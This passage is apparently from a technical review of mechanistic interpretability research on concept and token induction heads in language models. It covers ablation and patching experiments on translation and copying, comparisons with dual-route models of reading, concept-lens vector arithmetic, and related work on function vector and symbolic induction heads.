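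*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) comes closest to outside support for concept induction heads. It examines "reader heads", which select an earlier passage when a model reads a novel. A rule that picks the passage with the longest run of matching tokens chooses the same passage as these heads only about half the time, so they respond to more than a literal match. By contrast, the 40 heads whose attended passages best predict the next token all do so by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The paper describes its results as consistent "from the outside" with separate token and concept routes, meaning that the behaviour fits. It selected its reader heads differently, so they may not be the heads that the concept copying score would find.

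The same paper selected reader heads separately on two halves of its novels, and 13 of the 16 heads chosen on either half were chosen on both. A similar check would be useful for the concept copying score. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published one for the concept ranking, or an independent run of the concept copying score on a newer model. Feucht and colleagues have released their code and a demonstration notebook, so the main obstacle is computation. Scoring every head in a model of this size on 1,024 names takes about a million patched runs, each on a short prompt.

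## Switching off token-level or concept-level copying

A high copying score shows that a head can change what a model writes next, but not that the model depends on that head. Feucht and colleagues therefore removed the top heads in each ranking and measured which kinds of copying still worked. If models copy by two routes, removing token induction heads should damage verbatim copying and leave translation mostly intact, while removing concept induction heads should do the opposite.

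### Lists of ten words

Each prompt contains a numbered list of ten words and then a second list with a counterpart for each word. One of the translation prompts uses these words:

| Number | "French vocab" | "English translation" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | completement | completely |
| 2 | inconstitutionnalité | unconstitutionality |
| 3 | flocon | flake |
| 4 | chiens | dogs |
| 5 | vaccinés | inoculated |
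| 6 | racontée | told |
| 7 | spécialités | specialties |
| 8 | parfumée | fragrant |
| 9 | condensateur | capacitor |
| 10 | saumons | |

The prompt lists the ten French words, then the nine English ones and the number 10, and the correct answer is "salmon". In other versions, the model must give synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies of English words. In a nonsense version, it must exactly copy short strings of random tokens, such as "ence Camer" and "ercase". Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per task.

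Both lists have the same numbers, so a head can find the tenth item by matching "10." literally, whatever the task. After the match, copying the first token of "saumons" is right in a copying task but wrong in a translation task. The experiment therefore tests how heads copy and provides little evidence on whether they match by meaning.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. One antonym prompt pairs "messy" with "neat", but also "enlarge" with "cut" and "underwater" with "amphibious". A model could be marked wrong for giving a sensible antonym, which would lower its accuracy even with no heads switched off.

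The researchers mean-ablated the top $k$ heads of one ranking at a time and increased $k$ step by step. They took each head's average from 1,024 documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Their plots show accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy on the same task, so a fall in raw accuracy from 20% to 10% looks the same as a fall from 100% to 50%.

### What Llama-2-7b loses

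| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Accuracy collapses | Stays intact |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating French to English | Falls much more slowly than nonsense copying | Falls quickly |
| Giving antonyms | Falls much more slowly than nonsense copying | Falls quickly |
| Giving synonyms | Little or no change | Falls quickly |

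The synonym result calls for some caution because Llama-2-7b gets few synonyms right even when intact. If the intact model answered 10% correctly, that would be only about 100 correct answers, and a change of 10 or so could be due to chance.

Removing either group of heads barely affects English copying because the other group can still copy ordinary words. Feucht and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of head as working in parallel. If they are right, removing both groups together should destroy English copying. Testing this would require a comparison with removing the same number of random heads, since two groups of 80 make up almost a sixth of the model's heads.

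The translation result is more informative than the nonsense result. Token induction heads were ranked by how much they copy random tokens, so we would expect the model to copy nonsense less well without them. Concept induction heads were ranked using repeated names, with no French or antonyms involved, so they could easily have turned out to help only with spelling out names.

The translation result also gives some support to the lower part of the concept ranking, where scores differ very little. The gap between translation and nonsense copying is widest when about 80 heads are switched off, which suggests that the effect does not come from head 14.1 alone.

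Crosbie and Shutova used random heads from the same layers to check for general damage. This experiment instead compares the two groups of heads with each other. Both ablations remove the same number of heads but damage different tasks, so general damage can't explain the pattern. The comparison does not control for layer. Concept heads tend to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disturb more of the later computation. But the model still copies nonsense without the concept heads, which limits how general that disturbance can be.

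A model that stops translating may have lost either the word or the instruction to translate it. Removing function vector heads, which carry the instruction, also makes the model worse at translation.

Feucht and colleagues repeated some of the ablations in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed token length, using 256 prompts per task. Removing concept heads did less harm to translation when the French words were a single token. The separation between concept heads and token heads was still visible, but it was clearer for words of two or three tokens. They suggest that token heads may also copy meaning when a word is a single token, which makes sense because the next token is then the whole word.

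However, word frequency could explain part of the difference. Single-token words are usually more common, and a model may translate common words more robustly for reasons unrelated to length. Comparing one-token and two-token words that occur equally often would separate the two explanations.

### Differences between the four models

Llama-3-8b shows much the same separation, except that capitalising words seems to use both groups of heads. Capitalising falls between verbatim and semantic copying because the word stays the same but its tokens may change. Switching off either group could therefore plausibly make the model worse at it.

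In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying, although English copying remains accurate. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that concept heads and token heads overlap more in this model than in the Llama models, and the two rankings do share more heads near the top. Yin and Steinhardt's method of sparing shared heads would be a good way to test this. If removing only the concept heads that rank low for token copying leaves nonsense copying intact, the overlap explains the damage.

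Pythia-6.9b is a more serious exception. Removing its token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, all of which should survive if concept heads handle them separately. Capitalising and English copying hold up relatively well, so the model has not broken down altogether. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they guess that token and concept induction may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on far fewer tokens than the other models.

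Training length does not explain the differences among the other three models, though. OLMo-2-7b trained on twice as many tokens as Llama-2-7b but separates the two routes less cleanly. OLMo-2's public checkpoints would allow a better test of whether training length explains Pythia's result. If it does, a version of OLMo-2 saved after about 0.3 trillion tokens, the length of Pythia's training, should lose the ability to do semantic tasks under token ablation, as Pythia does, and later versions should gradually retain more of it. If the early version already behaves like the finished one, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the model's design.

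The clean result therefore comes from two of the four models, both made by Meta.

### Paraphrasing without token heads

Feucht and colleagues also had the models generate text after removing their top 32 token heads, about 3% of the total. One prompt gave a sentence from a Vladimir Nabokov novel and then started the sentence again. In it, the narrator rereads his comments on a poet's lines and catches himself "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". The intact models repeated the sentence word for word.

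Without its token heads, Llama-2-7b kept most of the content but changed the wording. It wrote "many times" for "in many cases" and mentioned the fiery orb before the opalescent light. OLMo-2-7b changed the meaning slightly, so that the narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b kept the beginning and then made up the rest, in which the narrator finds his comments generally true and agrees with them.

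Pythia stayed much closer to the original when the researchers removed only 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from. They made both changes at once, so either could be the reason.

The models mostly change whole phrases, though they also replace single words. They still copy a good deal of text verbatim. OLMo-2-7b reproduces ten words in a row, from "have caught myself" to "opalescent light from". Other token heads may have copied these words, or concept heads may have copied them one after another, and the output alone doesn't show which.

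Code is a stricter test than prose, because a rewritten program either does the same thing as the original or it doesn't. The researchers used a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list called `bar`. Llama-3-8b condensed it into one line:

`foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar)) if i % 2 == 0]`

This does the same job, and Feucht and colleagues judged it the only correct rewrite among the four models. Llama-2-7b also wrote a single line with the right test for even numbers, but it treats each item of `bar` as a list and applies the test to a counter that the line never sets. Pythia-6.9b wrote code that appends the list to itself.

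The results were more varied when the text was a list of ten English words. Llama-3-8b repeated the words but dropped their numbers. Llama-2-7b used them in sentences, the first about a woman who spends a long time in hospital after an accident. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b wrote lines such as "English to French" and "English-French dictionary" over and over, without repeating any of the listed words.

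Pythia's failure is surprising, because it copies English words fairly well in the scored task without its token heads. The scored task supplies nine of the ten answers, whereas here the model had to start the second list itself, which may explain the difference. Token heads may therefore help start the copying, an effect the scored task would largely fail to measure.

Each example is a single random sample, so another run could look better or worse. Scoring many outputs for both shared wording and shared meaning would show how reliably the models paraphrase. Removing 32 concept heads or 32 random heads instead would show whether the effect is specific to token heads.

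### The comparison with reading disorders

Feucht and colleagues liken the paraphrasing to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a stroke or an accident. People with deep dyslexia can understand written words but may read "canary" aloud as "parrot", or "bucket" as "pail". People with surface dyslexia can't read a word without first sounding it out. In the dual-route model of reading, deep dyslexia comes from damage to the sounding-out route and surface dyslexia from damage to the whole-word route.

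The reasoning behind the model relies on patients with opposite problems. Bullinaria describes a well-known pair in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). KT could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "tint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. WB had phonological dyslexia, which involves the same difficulty with made-up words as deep dyslexia but not its typical errors of meaning.

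Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. One patient can do only the first of two tasks, and another can do only the second. A natural explanation is that the tasks depend on separate modules and each patient has damage to a different one.

Llama-2-7b without its token heads reasonably matches WB, since both handle real words but not nonsense. The match between surface dyslexia and the loss of concept heads is looser. KT struggled with irregular words because their pronunciation breaks the usual rules, but no word is irregular for copying, since the model can copy every English word token by token. Losing concept heads affects the output only when it has to differ from the input, as in translation.

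Ablation has an advantage over studying patients, because brains adapt after an injury and this can change which abilities seem to be lost. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged an artificial network that reads single words and at first found only a small effect of the kind seen in surface dyslexia, where uncommon words with irregular spellings are the hardest to read. Retraining the damaged network turned this into a strong dissociation. Feucht and colleagues did not retrain their models, so relearning can't have exaggerated the differences they found.

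### Double dissociations without separate modules

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether a double dissociation is good evidence for separate modules. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) gives a well-known counterexample, using a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Damaging connections in one pathway mostly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while damaging those in another mostly impaired concrete words. Yet neither pathway was dedicated to one kind of word, and random damage to either could produce either impairment.

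Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result reflects a different use of terms more than a different conclusion. He and Chater found that networks without modules produce only single dissociations, provided they are large enough that individual units don't act as modules. The disagreement is partly about whether two pathways with different roles count as modules if both handle every kind of word, and the same question applies to attention heads.

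Llama-2-7b translates better after losing token heads than after losing concept heads, and the reverse is true of nonsense copying. The model must therefore use more than one resource. If both tasks relied on a single resource in different ways, the amount of damage could determine which task suffered more, but whichever version of the model kept more of the resource should do at least as well on both tasks.

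The heads could still form a continuum, with every head contributing to both tasks in different proportions. An invented model with four heads shows how this could produce the same result:

| Head | Contribution to nonsense copying | Contribution to translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 6 |

Each task has 16 points of support in total. Suppose a task fails when fewer than 8 points remain. Removing A and B leaves 5 points for nonsense copying and 11 for translation, so the model can translate but can't copy nonsense. Removing C and D has the opposite effect. This is a complete double dissociation, even though all four heads contribute to both tasks.

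Selecting the top heads from two rankings makes such a result more likely because it picks the extremes of the continuum. Heads 11.2 and 13.23 in Llama-2-7b have mixed attention scores, which would fit a continuum.

Bullinaria also warns that frequency can be confused with regularity. A network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common items that break the rules and rare items that follow them. Translation and nonsense copying differ in much the same way. Translating "chiens" as "dogs" follows no general rule, but the model has probably seen both words many times, whereas copying a nonsense string follows a simple rule, but the model has probably never seen the string. Using only rare words in the translation task would make the comparison fairer. If the model still translated them well without its token heads, frequency would be an unlikely explanation for the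 dissociation.

To answer the objection about a continuum, researchers would need to measure how much each head contributes to both tasks, using the logit of the correct answer as well as accuracy. In the invented model, removing head A takes 2 points of support away from translation, but accuracy stays the same because 14 points remain. The loss could still show up in the logit. Removing a head that matters for nonsense copying should leave the translation logits almost unchanged if the two routes are separate, whereas many heads will affect both tasks if they form a continuum.

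This test should include all 1,024 heads, since testing only the highest-ranked ones would again select the extremes. It should remove heads both singly and in small groups, because other heads can compensate when one is missing. Testing the model on unrelated tasks would help detect general damage. For example, removing the retrieval heads identified in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* left arithmetic and the recall of facts from training at their normal level.

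The existing ablations are useful even without this test. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that a double dissociation can't by itself reveal modules, but even a single dissociation can be a strong constraint if whole classes of models can't reproduce it. Ablating the heads that Llama-2-7b needs to copy nonsense leaves its ability to translate largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Olsson and colleagues' proposal, in which the same heads copy literally and translate. That version remains possible for Pythia-6.9b.

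## The meaning that concept induction heads carry

Llama-2-7b needs its concept induction heads to translate, but the ablations don't show what those heads write. They might write the meaning of a word, the foreign word itself, or the finished translation. To find out, Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another that used different languages and a different word.

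### Moving "child" into another prompt

Each prompt gives five worked translations and then a sixth word to translate. Suppose one prompt goes from Spanish to Italian and asks for "child", while the other goes from Japanese to Chinese and asks for "lemon". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the Spanish–Italian prompt and save the outputs of the top $k$ concept induction heads at the last token, just before the answer.
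2. Run the model on the Japanese–Chinese prompt and substitute the saved outputs for those of the same heads at its last token.
3. Let the model write ten tokens, repeating the substitution for each new token.

The answer can combine either word with either language:

| Word | In Italian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| child | bambino | 孩子 |
| lemon | limone | 柠檬 |

Without the substitution, the correct answer is 柠檬. With it, Llama-2-7b wrote "child" in Chinese, not the Italian "bambino" that would be expected if the heads carried the finished answer. The heads' outputs determined which word the model translated, while the language of the answer still came from the Japanese–Chinese prompt. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's total.

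The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one, and many words had several accepted translations. A model that wrote only the second character of 孩子 ("child") would pass. Chinese words are short, so accidental matches are more likely in Chinese than in Italian, but they could hardly produce a consistent switch from "lemon" to "child".

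Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other sets of languages, Russian–Spanish into English–Japanese and French–English into German–Russian. The patch worked least well with the last of these. They did not patch token induction heads or random heads for comparison, but they did patch function vector heads. In some language pairs, this changed the answer's language but not its meaning, so patching just any large group of heads does not produce the switch to "child".

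The Chinese answer could also arise if the heads write something specific to the Spanish word "niño" and later layers translate it into Chinese. Llama-2-7b may be able to make this translation even though the prompt's examples are in Japanese. The experiment therefore shows that the heads carry the word's meaning separately from the language of the answer, but they could still carry the language of the question.

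### Averaging a word over several languages

The prompts and the basic method come from an earlier study of the whole residual stream. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, one layer at a time, in Llama-2-7b. One prompt translated a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and the other translated a word such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. What the French–Chinese prompt produced depended on the patched layer:

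| Patched layer | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The model therefore settles the output language at the last token before it adds the word's meaning. A patch made between those two stages replaces the language, but the model can still retrieve "lemon" from the French word afterwards. "Book" in Chinese never appears, because a patch late enough to carry "book" also sets the output language to Italian. Feucht and colleagues obtained the equivalent of this missing answer by patching selected heads instead of the whole residual stream.

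The meaning arrives over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. The strongest concept induction head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, is slightly earlier, so it probably isn't the main source of the meaning on its own. This fits the finding that the patch works best with about 80 heads.

Dumas and colleagues also obtained "book" in Chinese, by patching at the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the residual stream there from a chosen layer onwards, and the later position then read "book" where it would have read "lemon". That result leaves the same doubt about whether the model stores "book" or the German word "Buch". To settle it, they compared two hypotheses. If meaning and language are separate, the vector for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is roughly a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, and averaging over $k$ languages gives

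$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) \;=\; z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the meaning and blurs the language parts together if the two are separate. If they are entangled, the average mixes five different things, and the model should struggle to translate it.

They averaged over prompts with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word compared with patching from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. The improvement also appeared in Llama-3-8b, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama-2-70b.

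This is good evidence that the model can use one representation of "book" for several languages. But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in other languages. Their result also concerns the residual stream as a whole, and nobody has yet reported the same test on the outputs of concept induction heads. If the average of the heads' outputs for "child" in five languages still produced 孩子, the explanation based on a specifically Spanish word would become much less likely.

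### Neutral between languages or close to English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make key decisions in a representation space closest to English, whatever the language of the input and output. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens score highest there. With French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, words that carry much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English, and appeared in the target language only at later layers.

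Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found something similar in the MLP layers of Llama-2-7b. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, what the MLPs added in about layers 16 to 26 was closer to English tokens than to tokens of the other languages. This difference then shrank in later layers.

These findings are compatible with the averaging experiment. A model could use the same vector for "child" whichever language it reads, and that vector could still be closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Averaging would not reveal this leaning towards English, because a leaning shared by all five languages would remain in the average.

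Schut and colleagues also steered models by adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the models wrote about. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed in the language of the prompt. This second result is harder to reconcile with a fully shared representation, because the source of the vector should make little difference if the model represents meaning identically in every language. However, the other vectors may have been noisier because the models handle those languages less well. Comparing vectors of equal quality would help separate the two explanations.

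Feucht and colleagues describe the concept heads' representations as language-agnostic but acknowledge a likely bias towards English, since the models were trained mainly on English text. Their patching experiment supports the claim that the representations can be expressed in several languages, but it doesn't measure whether they are equally close to each language.

A later part of the model must turn the representation into a word in the right language. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this step to MLP layers, and patching the last MLP layer changed the correct token's logit by up to 70%. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that answer questions about images. Holding the other late attention heads fixed made little difference to whether a patch changed the answer's language, which suggests that the late MLP layers produce the word.

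### Other heads that translation depends on

Several studies have searched for translation heads directly. Zhang and colleagues worked with single words. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, and Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, worked with whole sentences. All three used some form of patching, but with different pairs of prompts, so their heads can have quite different functions:

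| Study | Difference between the two prompts | What the heads probably carry |
|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Whether a name appeared earlier | The name to copy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the prompt names a target language | The instruction to translate |
| Lasnier and colleagues, "language heads" | Which language the example answers are in | The language of the answer |
| Lasnier and colleagues, "translation heads" | Whether the example answers match their questions | The instruction to keep the same meaning |
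| Brinton and colleagues | Which sentence the model has to translate | The content of the sentence |

Zhang and colleagues compared prompts such as "English: cloud - 中文:", where 中文 means "Chinese", with "English: cloud - Nothing:". Both contain "cloud", so a head that carries only the meaning of "cloud" behaves the same way in both, and the comparison does not detect it. In Llama-2-7b, fewer than 5% of heads changed the correct token's logit by more than 1%. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of them. Head 14.1 is not among Zhang and colleagues' five strongest heads for English to Chinese. Lasnier and colleagues applied their own test to the same model and classified four of those five as language heads.

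In their own experiments, Lasnier and colleagues kept the final question the same and changed the examples. Their main model was Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. For each kind of change, five to ten heads out of about a thousand stood out. The researchers describe language heads and translation heads as mostly separate, with a Jaccard index of 0.13 for the top 5% of each. The index divides the number of shared heads by the number in at least one group, so 0.13 means that about 23% of the heads in each group are also in the other. The groups are therefore largely distinct, but they overlap more than unrelated groups of this size, which would share about 5%.

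Despite their name, the translation heads probably don't act as concept induction heads. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts, then added the averages to the residual stream while the model read a sentence with no instruction or examples. When they did this with about 1% of heads from each group, Gemma-3-12B translated roughly as well as with an explicit instruction. An average over many prompts can't contain the meaning of the new sentence, so the model must have got that from other heads or from its normal processing. Averages from one pair of languages also worked for other pairs, as expected if they carry a general instruction to preserve meaning.

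Brinton and colleagues come closest to showing which heads carry meaning. They measured how much more probable a given correct translation became when the model's input contained the matching source sentence instead of an unrelated one. They then estimated how much each head contributed to the difference. The strongest heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in layers 15 to 20 in Aya-23-8B. The study covered all 56 directions between eight languages, and some heads ranked among the top 20 in every direction, so those heads are not specific to one pair of languages.

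They are in a similar location in Llama-3.1-8B to concept induction heads in the earlier Llama models. The top ten heads had much larger effects in translation than in copying a sentence in the same language, whereas Feucht and colleagues found their heads through copying. The two sets may still be the same heads, because a model can copy a sentence with its token induction heads alone, which would make any contribution from concept heads hard to see. Computing the concept copying score in Llama-3.1-8B would show how much the two sets overlap.

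Brinton and colleagues also removed the ten heads that most favoured correct translations into each language. BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation, fell about twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, but the effect on a grammar test was smaller. The heads therefore seem to carry information useful beyond translation. The estimates cover only the last position of the prompt, so they miss heads that collect the meaning at earlier words.

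A shared representation should also be detectable in translation quality. If a model maps every language into one space and generates text from it, translating among 18 languages takes 18 mappings in and 18 out, whereas a separate mechanism for each direction would require 306. Brinton and colleagues predicted Llama-3.1-8B's BLEU scores from one number for the source language and one for the target, which explained 93% of the variation. Large effects specific to a language pair are therefore unlikely, though a separate mechanism could exist without noticeably changing translation quality.

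The ability to translate by meaning may also develop later than copying. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it every 185 million tokens. After 9.5 billion tokens of training, it could repeat words with 94% accuracy, but it didn't begin translating words that share no tokens with their translations until around 11 billion. The model sometimes copied part of a word instead of translating it. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it copied the first token, "irr", and wrote "irréparable". The earlier appearance of copying is consistent with token induction developing before concept induction, but translation could also come later simply because it is harder.

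### Vector arithmetic with the concept lens

Patching shows what the heads pass on in one task. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht and colleagues looked instead at what the heads' weights would extract from any word. A head's OV matrix is the product of an output matrix $O$ and a value matrix $V$. For the set $C_{80}$ of the 80 highest-ranked concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b, the concept lens is the sum

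$$L_{C_{80}} = \sum_{(l,h)\, \in\, C_{80}} O_{(l,h)} V_{(l,h)}$$

where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix gives roughly what the 80 heads would write if they all attended to that position. It is only rough, because the heads sit in different layers and would normally read different versions of the hidden state. A token lens does the same with the top 80 token induction heads.

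Feucht and colleagues tested the lenses on a well-known kind of analogy, in which subtracting and adding word vectors completes a pattern. They gave the model "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state at the last token of "Athens", then did the same with Greece, China and Beijing. With $x$ for the hidden states at a chosen layer, the test is whether

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

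is closer to $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to any other word in the task.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows why a lens can help:

| Word | China (1) or Greece (0) | Capital (1) or country (0) | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The result has the right meaning, but its spelling value puts it at a distance of 3 from Beijing and only 1.4 from Athens, so the test picks Athens. A lens that removes the spelling column puts the result exactly on Beijing. In the real errors, too, the nearest word was often one of the three in the sum, especially in grammatical tasks.

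The concept lens reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as asking the model directly with five examples. The concept lens also did better than the token lens on capitals and family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". Summing the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads was less effective on these tasks, so the choice of heads matters.

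Tasks about spelling and grammar showed the opposite pattern, with the token lens better at completing sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for plural nouns such as "cows", which differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling, but only the token lens worked for verbs such as "searches", which differs from "search" mainly because of the subject. These results, from words that played no part in selecting the heads, support the idea that concept heads extract meaning and token heads extract form.

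Neither lens did better than the sum over all heads for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Accuracy was also low on several relations from a second set of tasks, including those that link national parks to their states. Opposites can't work in principle, because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Some results also depended on the words before the test word. Currencies were much harder without the opening "You will have to pay in", probably because a word such as "real" is ambiguous by itself.

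The candidates came only from the words in each task. The currency task has 30 countries, so there were at most about 60 candidates, and the correct word could rank first even if hundreds of unrelated words outside the task were closer. Testing against a large vocabulary would show how precise the arithmetic is. All of these results come from Llama-2-7b, and Feucht and colleagues did not compare the lenses with sums over 80 random heads.

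The lens does not strictly isolate a subspace of meaning either. Each head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, so it can write in at most 128 independent directions, but the sum of 80 matrices has the full rank of 4,096. A full-rank matrix can strengthen or weaken directions, but it removes none. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the summed matrix's strongest directions and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total. This is a loose limit, since 59 well-chosen directions would be enough to preserve every distance between the 60 candidate words. But the directions were chosen using only the heads' weights, not the test words, which suggests that much of what these heads extract about meaning lies in a smaller space.

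## Heads that carry a task, an abstract role or an opinion

To translate a word, a model needs information about the task and the target language as well as the word's meaning. Some attention heads carry this information about the task and language. Others carry an item's role in a pattern, or an opinion the user has stated. All of this is more abstract than a token, as is the output of a concept induction head. But to do induction, a head must also match the current position to an earlier one and copy information from there.

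### Function vector heads and the language of the answer

Function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, are easy to confuse with concept induction heads because translation depends on both and researchers find both by patching. To tell the two apart, Feucht and colleagues patched function vector heads between translation prompts in Llama-2-7b, as they had done with concept induction heads. In one experiment with 128 prompts, they patched the outputs from French–English prompts into German–Russian ones.

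Suppose the correct answer is "book" in English for the French–English prompt and "lemon" in Russian for the German–Russian prompt. Patching the function vector heads from the first prompt into the second tends to produce "lemon" in English, so only the language changes. Patching the concept heads instead tends to produce "book" in Russian.

The two patches worked best on different languages, though. Moving function vector heads' outputs from Spanish–Italian prompts into Japanese–Chinese ones did not switch the answer to Italian. The concept patch worked well on those prompts but was weakest from French–English into German–Russian. English may also be a special case because Llama-2-7b was trained mainly on English text. A patch that merely disrupted the instruction to answer in Russian might make the model fall back on English. Replacing the same heads' outputs with their average over unrelated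 text would test this. If the answers still switched to English, the patched outputs need not have carried an instruction to use English.

In both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the highest-scoring concept induction head is also the highest-scoring function vector head, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in each of the four models that Feucht and colleagues studied, and it is strongest in the Llama models, which have strong outliers.

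One head can lead both rankings because the scores respond to different parts of its output. Suppose the output for task $t$ and word $w$ is roughly a sum:

$$a_{t,w} \approx m_t + d_w$$

The function vector score uses an average over many prompts with different words, so the $d_w$ parts largely cancel and $m_t$ remains. The concept copying score is meant to detect $d_w$, the information about a particular name. But a head could also raise that score a little by signalling only that a name comes next, which is closer to $m_t$. This explanation is harder to rule out for head 14.1 in Llama-2-7b because that head also leads the function vector ranking.

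Head 14.1 ranks first on both lists, so both patches replaced its output. Yet one patch left the word unchanged and the other left the language unchanged, so this head can't determine the word or the language by itself. The other heads in the two groups must account for the difference between the two results.

Ablation doesn't separate function vector heads from concept heads as well as patching does. Removing either kind greatly lowered accuracy on the word-list tasks that token induction heads can't do, such as translation. Feucht and colleagues explain that a model needs both the instruction and the word to do these tasks.

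The function vector score does not measure attention, so a high score is not evidence of induction. A head might still identify the task by comparing the examples in an induction-like way.

### Induction over roles instead of tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe such a comparison. Their main task uses groups of three random tokens that follow one of two rules. In an ABA group, the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB group it repeats the second. The model sees two complete groups and has to finish a third:

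- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The answer is "ks". A marker separates the tokens, and literal induction on the last marker would copy something from an earlier group, which is always wrong because the groups share no tokens. Llama-3.1 70B gets 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first one and records that this token has role A.
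2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each earlier group and predict that role A comes next.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up which token has role A in the unfinished group and raise the logit of "ks".

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched outputs between two pairs of prompts. One pair changes the rule but keeps the answer, while the other keeps the rule but changes the answer:

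| Patched from | Patched into | Result if the head carries a role | Result if the head carries a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB groups, then "ixe, ks" (answer: ks) | ABA groups, then "ks, ixe" (answer: ks) | ixe | ks |
| ABA groups, then "ixe, ks" (answer: ixe) | ABA groups, then "ks, ixe" (answer: ks) | ks | ixe |

In the first row, a head that carried only the answer "ks" would change nothing, while a head that carried the role B would move the model towards "ixe", which isn't the correct answer to either prompt. This design therefore isolates an abstract role much better than a comparison in which the rule and the answer change together.

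The score measures how far the patch shifts the model's preference. With $y$ for the original answer, $y^*$ for the answer expected after patching, and $f$ and $f^*$ for the logits before and after,

$$s = \left(f^*[y^*] - f^*[y]\right) - \left(f[y^*] - f[y]\right)$$

If "ks" leads "ixe" by 5 before the patch and by 3 afterwards, the score is 2, even though the model still answers "ks".

The heads' attention largely matched the three stages. When Yang and colleagues ablated each of the three kinds of head in order of score, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. With random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to ablate almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

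The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, but they also retained some information about the tokens. A decoder trained to identify the rule from these outputs was still more than 98% accurate on new tokens. The outputs therefore contain a part that represents the rule independently of the tokens, although this doesn't show that later layers use only that part.

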